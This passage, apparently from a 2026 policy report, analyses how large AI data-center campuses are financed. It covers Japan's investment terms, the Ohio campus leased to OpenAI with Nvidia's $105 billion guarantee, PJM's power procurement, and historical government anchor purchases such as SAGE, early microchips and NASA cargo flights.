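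The two countries split the cash a project has left after its running costs. Each gets half until Japan has been repaid, and then the United States gets 90%.

Suppose Japan provides all $10 billion for a power plant that has $1.5 billion a year to distribute for 30 years. The result depends on how much interest counts toward Japan's repayment.

| | No interest | 5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Time until Japan is repaid | 13 years | 22.5 years |
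| Japan's total over 30 years | $12.5 billion | $18 billion |
| US total over 30 years | $32.5 billion | $27 billion |

Without interest, Japan would earn a little over 2% a year, less than it could get from US government bonds. With 5% interest, it would do about as well as an ordinary lender, but only if the plant is very profitable. Interest on $10 billion is $500 million in the first year, so if the plant distributed only $1 billion a year, Japan's half would just cover the interest and Japan would never get its $10 billion back. The United States would still collect $500 million a year without having invested anything.

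These terms make Japan a more patient investor than a bank would be, so a power plant that private lenders would turn down could still get built.

So far, Japan has lent much less than it pledged. The first loans, in May 2026, came to $2.2 billion, or 0.4% of the pledge. To provide the rest by the deadline, Japan would then have needed to average about $17 billion a month. The list of chosen projects has grown faster than the lending. By March 2026, Lutnick had announced projects in Ohio, Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Texas, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

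### The plan for Portsmouth

The Ohio project takes its name from the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which for decades enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and power stations. The Department of Energy owns the site and is still cleaning up the contamination. On March 20, 2026, officials held a groundbreaking ceremony there for a 10 GW data center campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing.

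A fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026) sets out the main parts of the deal:

- The department leases land to an affiliate of SB Energy, which helps pay for a faster cleanup.
- Japan provides $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW of new gas power.
- SB Energy pays for $4.2 billion of new transmission, including 765-kilovolt lines and four substations, which it is developing with the utility AEP Ohio.

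In March, the department named SB Energy as the builder of the gas plants. But SB Energy filed to go public around the start of September, and in the filing, as quoted in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026), the company said that it does not expect to own or operate the plants and that another SoftBank affiliate is developing them. Latitude Media reports that the US government will own the gas plant. That would fit the agreement with Japan, which gives the United States control of each project company.

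Controlling the plant could let the government decide who gets its power. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick was involved in that decision and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the project. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026; amount in Singapore dollars).

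If the report is right, the government would do more than facilitate this part of the project. A government-owned plant would power the private data centers, and a cabinet member would help choose the customer. His choice matters a great deal to OpenAI and its competitors, but it probably matters less for how much compute gets built, because at least three other large companies were interested in the same power.

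### OpenAI's lease

OpenAI announced on August 17 that it would lease about 8 GW for 20 years, counting only the power for the computers. The whole campus would need about 10 GW, which is why reports give both figures.

OpenAI has a separate lease for each of the 17 planned buildings. According to SB Energy's share filing, the buildings have a combined capacity of 8,024 megawatts, or 472 megawatts each (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*). Each building would therefore have more than half the capacity of the whole Abilene campus.

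According to OpenAI (2026), the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing, and the company starts paying only when completed capacity is available. This protects OpenAI financially from delays. If the gas plant opens three years late, SB Energy goes three years without OpenAI's rent. OpenAI loses the computing it had planned on, but it can look for capacity elsewhere.

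SB Energy also gave OpenAI rights to buy its shares in return for becoming a tenant, Li Jia reports on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, citing a draft of the share filing that the Wall Street Journal had obtained. By the end of June, those rights were worth about $5.5 billion. OpenAI had also invested $500 million in SB Energy. SoftBank, which controls SB Energy, is a major investor in OpenAI.

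The lease is therefore weaker evidence of demand than a lease between unconnected companies would be. OpenAI gains if investors value SB Energy more highly, and a 20-year lease encourages them to do so. But interest from OpenAI's competitors suggests that SB Energy could have found another tenant for at least part of the campus.

SB Energy has little experience with projects like this. It began as a renewable energy developer in 2019, and in June 2026 its operating assets were about 2.2 GW of solar power and batteries. Its revenue was $138.7 million in the first half of 2026, while its backlog of data center contracts was $430 billion. The company wanted to raise $5–7 billion by selling shares, but it has since considered waiting until December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

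### Nvidia's guarantee

Lenders would normally hesitate to finance this campus, since the developer has never opened a data center and the tenant has a weak credit record. Nvidia provided a guarantee of up to $105 billion. SB Energy says in the draft filing that its ability to finance the Ohio campus depends largely on this guarantee.

Nvidia's guarantee supports the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW, which matches nine of the 17 buildings. It doesn't cover the chips. Under the terms Nvidia disclosed to regulators, it has to pay only if a building is ready for use and OpenAI then becomes insolvent or misses its payments. It would then cover the gap between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever the owner recovers from a new tenant or a sale.

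Suppose the minimum for one building is $10 billion. If OpenAI defaults and the owner recovers $7 billion by leasing the building to someone else, Nvidia pays $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, but an insolvent company could probably repay only a small part.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus* reports that after a default, Nvidia can also take over the lease itself or wait up to a year while paying some of the project's costs. The guarantee ends after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI ends the lease or earns a satisfactory credit rating. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia says it expects the guarantee to take effect in stages between 2028 and 2030 and its own exposure to fall as OpenAI pays rent.

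The guarantee starts only when a building is ready, so it doesn't protect lenders if SB Energy runs out of money during construction or the power never arrives. It should still help with construction loans, because lenders can expect the finished building to be worth at least the guaranteed minimum.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day on the news, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). By August 14, the reported figure was under $120 billion, and the companies settled on $105 billion three days later.

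Most of this reduction probably came from covering fewer buildings. If the $250 billion was for all 8 GW, a guarantee for 4.25 GW at the same rate would have been about $133 billion. The smaller capacity would then account for $117 billion of the $145 billion cut, and lower support per gigawatt for the other $28 billion. Nvidia has the option to extend the guarantee to the other eight buildings, so its total commitment could grow again.

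Even the smaller amount for the Ohio guarantee is 30 times Nvidia's maximum exposure from similar guarantees for other data centers. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put that exposure at $3.5 billion, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27*.

In return, Nvidia becomes the only supplier of AI chips on the campus. Nvidia expects $150–200 billion in revenue each time OpenAI fills the first 4.25 GW with a new generation of Nvidia equipment. It also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Nvidia, 2026).

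Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier is helping to finance demand for its own products. Nvidia rejects the description, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease, but the guarantee exists in case OpenAI can't. OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak. New tenants would then be hard to find, so Nvidia could owe the most at a time when its own sales were probably falling.

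For the government, this arrangement is much safer than guaranteeing the leases itself. SB Energy said in *Portsmouth Data Center*, its application for help from the federal council that coordinates permits, that it did not expect any federal financing for the data centers. Nvidia provided the backing that might otherwise have come from a federal loan guarantee, and it had a commercial reason to do so.

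### What exists in late 2026

The table compares the partners' announcements with the latest available record of each part.

| Part of the project | Announced | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First 800 megawatts | Available in 2028 | Grading starting on a limited area; construction due to begin by the end of the year |
| Rest of the 8 GW | Complete by 2032 | Leased, but not under construction |
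| Gas power | 9.2 GW | Not financed, built or contracted as of SB Energy's share filing |
| Transmission | $4.2 billion of lines and substations | High-voltage equipment secured by March, according to the Energy Department |
| Site | Former uranium plant | Most buildings planned for private land nearby |
| Federal wetland permit | Application filed in May | Delayed after a change to the site |
| Local taxes | Exemption in return for fixed payments | Terms under public review |

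The March ceremony took place on federal land, but SB Energy expects to put most of the buildings elsewhere. In its application to the permitting council, the company described about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site and did not request permitting help from the Energy Department. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports just over 1,000 acres in the company's state permit filings in August.

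By November, that area had shrunk to less than 500 acres (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). SB Energy still plans a 10 GW campus and says this application doesn't include all of its projects. Some buildings may still be built on the federal site, but the federal lease has probably done little to speed up the first ones.

The federal site may still have helped indirectly. Its uranium plant used about 2 GW at its peak, so the area already had strong grid connections. That probably helps explain why OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to run largely on AEP's existing equipment. Like the old substation at Abilene, those connections long predate the current administration's interest in data centers.

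Although the project is on private land, SB Energy needs an individual Army Corps permit and a federal environmental review because it plans to fill streams and wetlands. The company asked the permitting council to help manage the process. In late September, the council reported that the permit would be delayed because SB Energy had changed the project area to avoid a cultural site.

The project is a useful test of fast-track permitting because it had strong political support and the council's help. The delay came from a problem with the site. A faster agency might have found the problem earlier, but SB Energy would still have had to redraw its plans.

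The construction schedule has slipped a little. SB Energy had planned to start in October, but in mid-November it was only beginning to grade the land it had permits for. OpenAI gives a firmer date for the first phase than SB Energy. It expects the first 800 megawatts to be available in 2028, while an SB Energy spokesperson told Forster only that capacity would come online "in phases beginning in 2028," the same wording as Nvidia's August announcement of the deal.

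SB Energy's wording is easier to meet. The first building at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to operation. At that pace, the first Ohio building would be in operation in spring 2028. At Epoch AI's median pace for a full gigawatt, the whole first phase would be ready between late 2028 and mid-2029.

Local terms are also unsettled. Pike County (2026) published a proposal on November 18 but still has to hear public comments and reach a final agreement. The proposal would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, the company would pay local governments and schools $1.5 billion if it builds all 17 buildings. It would owe $120 million of that by September 2029 even if no building was operating. This guaranteed payment could make local opposition less likely, because residents would get something even if the project stalls.

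### The gas plant decides most of the outcome

The first 800 megawatts are at most a tenth of the campus's planned capacity. Almost all the rest needs new power plants and lines, and Japanese money could make the biggest difference there.

The plant would be expensive, at $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. If Japan charged 5% interest and the cash were split as in the example above, the plant would need to earn more than $3.3 billion a year after fuel and other running costs before Japan recovered any of the money it put in. That is about $41 per megawatt-hour even if the plant ran at full power all year. PJM's capacity payments would cover only about $1.1 billion of the $3.3 billion at the 2027–28 price, so the rest would have to come from selling electricity.

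The gas plant and the campus therefore depend on each other, because the plant needs a customer that will buy a lot of power for many years and OpenAI can't use most of its lease without the plant. Nvidia's guarantee helps connect the two by covering some of the power and transmission costs as well as the buildings, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*.

However, money can't shorten the wait for turbines. The Energy Department announced in March that the partners had secured equipment with long delivery times, but the only example it gave was high-voltage electrical equipment. There doesn't seem to be a public turbine order for the 9.2 GW plant. The IEA estimates a wait of about five years for new orders, so turbines ordered now would arrive around the end of 2031.

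That is too late for Nvidia's schedule. Nvidia expects the first 4.25 GW of computers to be in service by 2030, and they would need about 5.3 GW of power in total. Even if the existing grid powers the first phase, the campus would need more than 4 GW of additional supply by then. Unless SoftBank's affiliate has already reserved turbines, it would have to find used or smaller ones. PJM is unlikely to supply that much from its existing plants, because it is already short of capacity.

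Salley found state filings from September and October for six data center buildings, a gas plant of up to 1.77 GW and a 33-mile gas pipeline. A plant that size could power about three of the leased buildings. Not all of these projects had final state approval, but a specific application for 1.77 GW is better evidence of coming supply than an announcement of 9.2 GW.

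## Promising to buy: how offtake agreements work and what the government buys now

When SB Energy filed to go public, the gas plant planned for OpenAI's Ohio campus had no signed contracts. Lenders rarely finance a large power plant until someone has agreed to buy its output. A government can promise to be that buyer.

### Why a signed buyer makes a project easier to finance

A lender to a single project wants the cash left each year after running costs to exceed the debt payments by a safe margin. The coverage ratio is that cash divided by the debt payments. At a ratio of 1.3, a project that owes $10 million a year needs $13 million left after running costs.

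The lender also counts only income it trusts. If the project will sell at market prices, the lender assumes those prices will be low. If a reliable buyer has agreed to a fixed price, the lender can count the full amount. The largest possible loan is:

**Loan = (counted income ÷ 1.3) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r**

r is the interest rate and n is the number of years to repay. The part after the multiplication sign converts a yearly payment into the loan it can repay. For 15 years at 7%, that part is 9.11.

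Suppose a power plant costs $800 million and its owner expects it to earn $100 million a year after running costs. The lender counts only 40% of the expected income from output that no one has agreed to buy.

| Output sold in advance | Income the lender counts | Largest yearly debt payment | Loan | Owners' own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $30.8 million | $280 million | $520 million |
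| Half | $70 million | $53.8 million | $490 million | $310 million |
| All | $100 million | $76.9 million | $701 million | $99 million |

Selling half the output in advance lets the plant borrow 75% more, even though its expected income hasn't changed.

Real lenders are often stricter about unsold output. Bankers interviewed in projectfinance.law's *Cost Of Capital* (2026) gave typical ratios of 1.25 to 1.30 for solar farms with long-term buyers and 1.75 for sales at market prices. One of them, Ralph Cho of Apterra, said financing becomes difficult once more than 25 to 30% of a project's revenue depends on the market. In *Navigating Uncertainty* (2026), a survey by the clean energy industry group ACORE, most investors and developers put the limit at 10 to 25%. A plant that has sold only half its output might therefore get no project loan.

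Data centers can borrow even more if a hyperscaler has signed the contract. Cho said that lenders then accept a ratio of 1.15, which would raise the largest loan in the example to $792 million, almost the whole cost. Lenders are much warier of CoreWeave, a younger cloud company. They charge 3.25 to 4.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate on loans for data centers that it rents, compared with about 1.5 points on construction loans for straightforward power projects.

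The US government is a very reliable payer, but its usual contracts would be hard to borrow against. The law firm Clifford Chance's guide *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) calls a tenant's right to leave at will a "non-starter" for a good bond rating. Rating agencies give little or no weight to renewals that the tenant can decline. Federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience, and federal agencies generally can't commit for more than five years without special authority from Congress. To match a private lease, the government would probably have to sign for about 15 years and agree to cover the remaining debt if it left early.

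### Four kinds of promise

| Form | What the buyer promises | What the seller still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed purchase | To buy a set amount at a set price | Delivering late or over budget |
| Price floor | To pay the difference if the market price falls below a set level | Finding customers |
| Advance market commitment | To buy a new product if someone develops it | Failing to develop it, or losing the sales to a competitor |
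| Capacity reservation | To pay for a plant to be available, even if the buyer doesn't use it | Keeping the plant ready |

A price floor can cost the government nothing if prices stay high, but it gets expensive if they collapse. With a fixed purchase, the government at least receives something it can use or resell.

An advance market commitment suits a product that doesn't exist yet or that companies see no profit in making. In 2009, for example, donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A capacity reservation suits something the buyer needs only occasionally, such as a power plant that runs on the hottest days.

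### Vaccines and synthetic fuels

Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, combined several of these forms. Between May and August 2020, the government ordered 800 million doses of six vaccines before any of them had finished its trials. It agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses once regulators had authorized the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Other companies received money earlier for trials and production, including $1.6 billion for Novavax.

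US regulators authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020 and the Novavax vaccine in July 2022. They never authorized two of the six vaccines. The government had accepted that some orders would fail, because each month of the pandemic cost far more than an unused vaccine. The program saved time mainly by having factories make doses while the trials were still running. Its effect varied by company. Pfizer paid for its own development and would probably have finished without the order, while Novavax had much less money.

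The Synthetic Fuels Corporation did much worse. Congress created it in 1980, after oil prices had soared, to help companies make fuel from coal and oil shale. It could eventually have received up to $88 billion, and Congress wanted production to reach 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. The corporation relied on loan guarantees and price guarantees, which work like a price floor. In one of its largest deals, it promised up to $620 million for a Dow plant in Louisiana that turned coal into gas.

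Then the price of oil fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to less than $15 in 1986. Each drop made the price guarantees more expensive, and cheap oil removed the reason for making the fuel. By the time Congress closed the corporation in 1986, it had supported only a handful of projects, and production was far below the target.

A promise to buy is riskiest when a much cheaper alternative could appear before the contract ends. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation took this risk when it promised high prices, for many years, for a product that competed with ordinary oil. Warp Speed faced less of it because it bought something people needed within months and could not get elsewhere.

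### The government is a small customer for compute

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million is about a thousandth of the more than $800 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five hyperscalers to spend on capital projects in 2026. The Pentagon's older cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle has a ceiling of $9 billion over several years, about 1% of the hyperscalers' expected spending in 2026 alone. The AI and cloud contracts also cover software and services, so only part of the money pays for compute.

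None of these contracts is a promise to rent a data center before a company builds it. The White House allowed for such promises in its July 2025 order on data centers, but there doesn't seem to be a public example of the Commerce Department making one for compute.

The Pentagon wants to spend much more. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 1.1 GW of capacity, or less if secure buildings cost more than commercial ones. The request is about 6% of what the hyperscalers are likely to spend in 2026.

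Most of this money would probably go to data centers that the government owns, with a smaller role for contractors' facilities. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that $29.5 billion is for an "AI Arsenal" of secure, government-owned data centers and the chips inside them. That would be closer to a direct state effort than to facilitation. The $29.5 billion is only a request, and in August 2026 one of the four main congressional committees had still not marked up the defense budget (McDougall 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*).

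### Uranium and critical minerals

The federal government has gone further in promising to buy the materials that data centers and their power plants depend on. In January 2026, the Department of Energy awarded three companies $900 million each to provide enriched uranium over the next decade.

Enriched uranium suits this kind of help. Companies don't want to build enrichment plants until reactor owners order fuel, and developers of new reactors struggle to raise money until they know they can get fuel. A government order lets companies build the enrichment plants before reactor owners place orders. The benefit to data centers will come slowly, since most new reactors won't open until the 2030s. Existing reactors may benefit sooner, because a US ban on Russian uranium allows no exceptions after 2027.

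The best-known price floor is for rare earths. In July 2025, the Pentagon guaranteed that the mining company MP Materials would get at least $110 a kilogram over ten years for its neodymium-praseodymium, a metal used in powerful magnets. This was almost twice the market price at the time. If the market price is $60, the government pays the company the remaining $50.

The aim was to reduce dependence on China, which can push competitors out of business by selling cheaply. The price floor protects a mine from this, but it carries the same main risk as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, because the government pays most when the metal is cheapest.

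The Pentagon has asked Congress for another $48.7 billion for critical minerals in 2027, including $18.0 billion for the national stockpile. That is more than it requested for AI infrastructure, but the money would cover more than 50 materials with thousands of uses. Rare-earth magnets go into missiles, cars and hard drives, but a shortage of them isn't delaying AI campuses.

Shortages of transformers and gas turbines do delay data centers, but there doesn't seem to be a federal purchase commitment of similar size for either. A federal order for several years' worth of standard transformers could persuade manufacturers to expand, and the government could resell the transformers to utilities. It might lose some money if demand fell, but transformers last for decades.

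### PJM's plan to buy new power supply

The grid operator PJM would make the largest purchase commitment directly linked to data centers. Its regular auctions fix capacity payments for only one year at a time, and a gas plant built on such short-term income can borrow less. *Financial Cases and Methods*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, assumes that debt covers 55% of a gas plant's construction cost, compared with 80% for a solar farm with a long-term buyer.

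In January 2026, the White House and governors from the region urged PJM to hold an auction offering new power plants 15 years of guaranteed revenue. They wanted it to start by September 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand*. The Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) says their agreement should lead to more than $15 billion of new plants. Data centers would pay for the plants built on their behalf, even if they never used the power.

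PJM filed its plan with federal regulators on July 31. The main terms, as described in PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), were:

- **Amount:** 6,831 megawatts, the shortfall in the auction for the year starting in June 2028
- **Length:** up to 15 years
- **Price:** an average of at most $555 per megawatt per day
- **Deadline:** plants must be running by June 1, 2032

At the maximum price, one gigawatt would earn about $203 million a year, or $3.0 billion over 15 years. That is most of the $3.6 billion per gigawatt that the Ohio gas plant is expected to cost, before interest. The plant would also earn money by selling electricity.

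PJM has not bought anything yet. It had planned to accept offers from September 30, but FERC suspended the plan on September 29 for five months. The regulators' main concern was who would pay, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026). PJM filed a revised plan on October 29, under which it would take offers in March 2027 and announce the results on May 10, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

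The purchase may also be small. PJM will recalculate the shortfall before buying, and the lower forecasts that Howland reported could cut it to 630 megawatts, about half of what the Abilene campus uses.

| Amount bought | Highest cost per year | Highest cost over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6,831 megawatts | $1.4 billion | $20.8 billion |
| 630 megawatts | $0.13 billion | $1.9 billion |

PJM would charge these costs to the companies that supply electricity, not to the federal government. State consumer advocates objected to the original plan in their joint *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Comments* because a supplier would still be billed for a data center that never opened, and couldn't pass the bill on to it. The revised plan doesn't fully remove this problem because it still divides the costs according to forecast growth. Someone has to bear this risk, because a lender won't trust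 a 15-year contract that ends when a data center drops out.

Even a successful purchase may not bring power sooner. A developer that wins a contract in May 2027 and then orders a gas turbine might wait five years for it, until just before the June 2032 deadline. Winning plants also get no special treatment when they apply to connect to the grid, according to PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). PJM will favor plants that can start earliest, so the contracts will probably go to developers that already have equipment and a place in the connection queue. These developers may need only a 15-year contract to get a loan.

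### When would a promise to buy compute matter?

Private companies already sign the kind of contract lenders want, such as OpenAI's 20-year leases in Ohio. When a tenant has weak credit, a stronger company sometimes covers the risk, as Nvidia does in Ohio. Google does the same for the cloud company Fluidstack, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*. If the government rented a campus that a hyperscaler also wanted, the lease would mostly change who used the chips.

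A federal promise to buy compute would matter more if private demand fell. Lenders might then stop trusting leases from AI companies, and developers could abandon half-finished campuses that already had electricity. A long government contract could get such a campus finished, and the government could probably negotiate a low price. But the government would need a real use for the compute, such as scientific research or defense, or the contract would only rescue the owner.

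The need for secure sites is a better reason for the government to promise purchases in advance. A data center for classified work needs stronger physical protection and staff with security clearances. Few commercial tenants would pay extra for these, so a private developer would want a long government contract before building one.

So far, the government has mainly offered land for large AI campuses. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (NNSA, 2026). The same month, the Department of Energy announced a privately funded campus costing more than $100 billion at its Paducah site in Kentucky (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). If private investors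 do finance these campuses, they won't have needed a federal promise to buy compute.

The main argument against such a promise is that chips quickly become outdated. Suppose the market price of a given amount of compute falls by 30% a year, and the government agrees to pay today's price for five years. It would pay about four times the market price in the fifth year, and 80% more over the whole contract than if it had bought at the market price each year. Prices don't always fall that steadily, and a shortage can keep older chips valuable. But a 15-year contract at a fixed price per unit of compute would almost certainly end up far above the market price.

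The government could avoid much of this by contracting for the building and the computers separately. It could sign a 15-year lease for a secure building with a power supply, since the developer needs such a lease to get a loan. It could then buy or rent chips every few years at current prices. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio similarly excludes the chips.

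## Governments as first large customer for computers, microchips and rockets

The US government is a minor customer for computing power in 2026, but it was once the main customer for computers and microchips. In the 1950s, it paid for most of the country's work on computers, and in 1962 it bought nearly every microchip that American companies sold. After 2006, NASA helped private companies develop rockets by paying for cargo flights. Economists call such a buyer an anchor customer, because its orders make a new product or plant worth financing.

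### SAGE and IBM

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force wanted to detect enemy bombers early enough to stop them. It paid for SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of radars and computers that tracked aircraft across North America and helped officers send fighters to intercept intruders. MIT designed the system and chose IBM in October 1952 to work on the computers. IBM won the production contract in February 1954, according to *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971* (1980), a history of the computer industry from the government's antitrust case against IBM.

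IBM built 56 computers for SAGE. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts IBM's earnings from the project at over $500 million, while the Computer History Museum's *SAGE* gives more than $1 billion over the system's life. IBM gives a price of $30 million per computer, or about $1.7 billion for all 56. Some of these figures may include maintenance while others don't.

SAGE brought in 80% of IBM's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, according to the company. Over the 1950s as a whole, SAGE and a program for the B-52 bomber provided more than half of IBM's domestic computer revenue. The National Research Council estimates that the government provided about three-quarters of the money in the entire computer field.

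Private demand for computers looked tiny at first. In 1950, the prevailing opinion was that eight or ten computers would satisfy everyone's needs, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*. Defense agencies and related companies sent IBM 30 letters of intent for the 701, its first large electronic computer, at a planned rent of $8,000 a month. All but six were withdrawn when IBM raised the rent to $15,000, but the company still built 19 of the machines.

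IBM learned to manufacture core memory, which stores data in tiny magnetic rings, through its work on SAGE. MIT had developed this memory with military money, but IBM had to make millions of identical rings. It built equipment that partly automated threading them together and testing them. IBM then used core memory in the 704, a commercial computer first delivered in 1955 that was two to three times as fast as the 701. Core memory remained the standard until the 1970s.

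While working on SAGE, IBM also learned to connect distant computers by telephone line and to keep a second computer ready in case the first failed. It drew on this experience for SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on SAGE, and many later worked on commercial computers.

SAGE's effect on computer prices is hard to judge because each new computer could do more than the last. Output is easier to track, and the biggest increase had little to do with SAGE. IBM expected to build 250 units of the 650, a smaller computer that rented for $3,250 a month, but ended up building about 1,800. It had announced the 650 in 1953, before winning the SAGE production contract, and the machine used a rotating magnetic drum instead of core memory. IBM's sales department had forecast that only the kind of customer that rented the 701 would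 rent a 650 at that price, but companies wanted it for payroll and inventory as well as engineering.

Private demand was much larger than IBM realized, and IBM would probably have learned this from selling the 650, even without SAGE. The defense work even took engineers away from IBM's commercial computers. Haigh (2009) writes in *Computing the American Way* that historians see the office machine business as by far the most important predecessor of the computer industry. IBM already had business customers and a sales force that knew them.

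But the technology owed much more to the military. The *Military Roots* chapter of *Creating the Computer* describes the first commercial computers as direct copies or adaptations of machines developed for military users. Without SAGE, companies would still have bought computers in the 1950s, but they would probably have waited longer for fast machines with reliable memory.

SAGE also affected which company sold those machines. In a 1954 analysis, IBM managers concluded that if a competitor had won the contract, it might have pushed IBM into second place. By the early 1960s, IBM led the commercial computer industry, which no longer depended on government orders.

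### Microchips for Minuteman and Apollo

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components in one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first chip in 1958 without government funding. The next year, Robert Noyce of Fairchild found a practical way to mass-produce them.

Private customers were skeptical of microchips. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using them in its System/360 computers. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) recounts how government orders started large-scale production. In 1962, NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon missions would use chips, and the Air Force soon made the same choice for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both accepted the risk of a new technology because chips were small and had fewer connections that could fail.

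Apollo's guidance computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. That comes to only $4–6 million, but it made Apollo the largest customer until Minuteman overtook it in 1965. Slomovic gives the following figures for the whole market, with estimates for the government's purchases up to 1964. The last column is total sales minus those purchases.

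| Year | Total chip sales | Government purchases | Government share | Private purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $1 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $6 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $70 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $130 million |
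| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $197 million |

The government bought more chips every year, but private demand grew much faster and overtook it in 1967.

Prices fell quickly over the same period. In May 1964, the trade magazine Electronics (1964) was already asking whether a price war had begun. By November 1965, a simple Fairchild chip cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). That was at most a twentieth of what Apollo had paid, although the chips weren't identical and the military wanted unusually reliable parts. In the late 1950s, the military paid about twice as much as private customers for semiconductor devices. If it paid the same premium for chips, the price of a comparable chip fell by a factor of 10 to 15.

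The government paid high prices early on, which made it worthwhile for companies to invest in production. Its large orders then gave them practice, which matters a lot in chipmaking because early production lines waste many chips. The government also paid as work progressed, so companies had cash before they delivered. It wanted more than one supplier for each chip, so companies had to share what they knew.

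The government helped the microchip industry much more by buying chips than by trying to invent them. The Army spent $26 million on a different way of shrinking electronics, and the Navy and Air Force backed their own approaches, but none of these led to the chip. Slomovic quotes an MIT study that found that almost none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defense-sponsored projects.

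Slomovic also considers the argument that the industry would have developed anyway, and that government help brought it forward by a few years at most. This is plausible, because private customers were already buying 61% of all semiconductor devices, mostly transistors, in 1962. As computers grew, their makers would also eventually have needed chips to keep them small and reliable. But even Kilby's invention does not clearly support this argument, because Texas Instruments apparently had military customers in mind when he made it.

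But a difference of a few years matters a lot when a technology is improving this fast. Private companies bought almost no chips until 1964 but bought $197 million worth in 1968. If private demand had started three years later and then grown at the same pace, they would have bought only about $22 million worth in 1968.

### Cargo and crew flights for NASA

In 2006, NASA was preparing to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. Through its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services program, it offered companies fixed sums to help develop rockets and cargo capsules. It paid when a company reached an agreed milestone, such as an engineering review or a test. The companies raised the rest of the money themselves and owned what they built.

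*Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of the program, puts the program's original budget at $500 million. NASA later added $300 million to ensure deliveries would be available after the Shuttle retired. The program office never had more than 14 NASA employees, compared with hundreds on a traditional program, although it could call on more than 100 technical experts across the agency.

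NASA then used a similar approach to fly astronauts. The table shows the main development agreements for cargo and the 2014 contracts for crew.

| Company | Purpose | Amount from NASA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Cargo | $396 million | First delivery in 2012 |
| Orbital Sciences | Cargo | Up to $288 million | First delivery in 2013 |
| Rocketplane Kistler | Cargo | $32 million of a possible $207 million | NASA ended the agreement in 2007 |
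| SpaceX | Crew | Up to $2.6 billion | First astronauts in 2020 |
| Boeing | Crew | Up to $4.2 billion | Years of delays |

NASA was the main customer for American cargo flights to the space station, but it had a smaller share of the wider launch market, because private companies had been paying for satellite launches since the 1980s. SpaceX could therefore hope to sell its Falcon 9 rocket to other customers too, which made it easier to raise private money.

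#### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

SpaceX said it developed Falcon 9 for about $300 million. NASA used a cost model to estimate what development would have cost under its usual approach, in which it supervises a contractor closely and pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives two sets of results, in 2010 dollars.

| Estimate | NASA's usual approach | More commercial approach |
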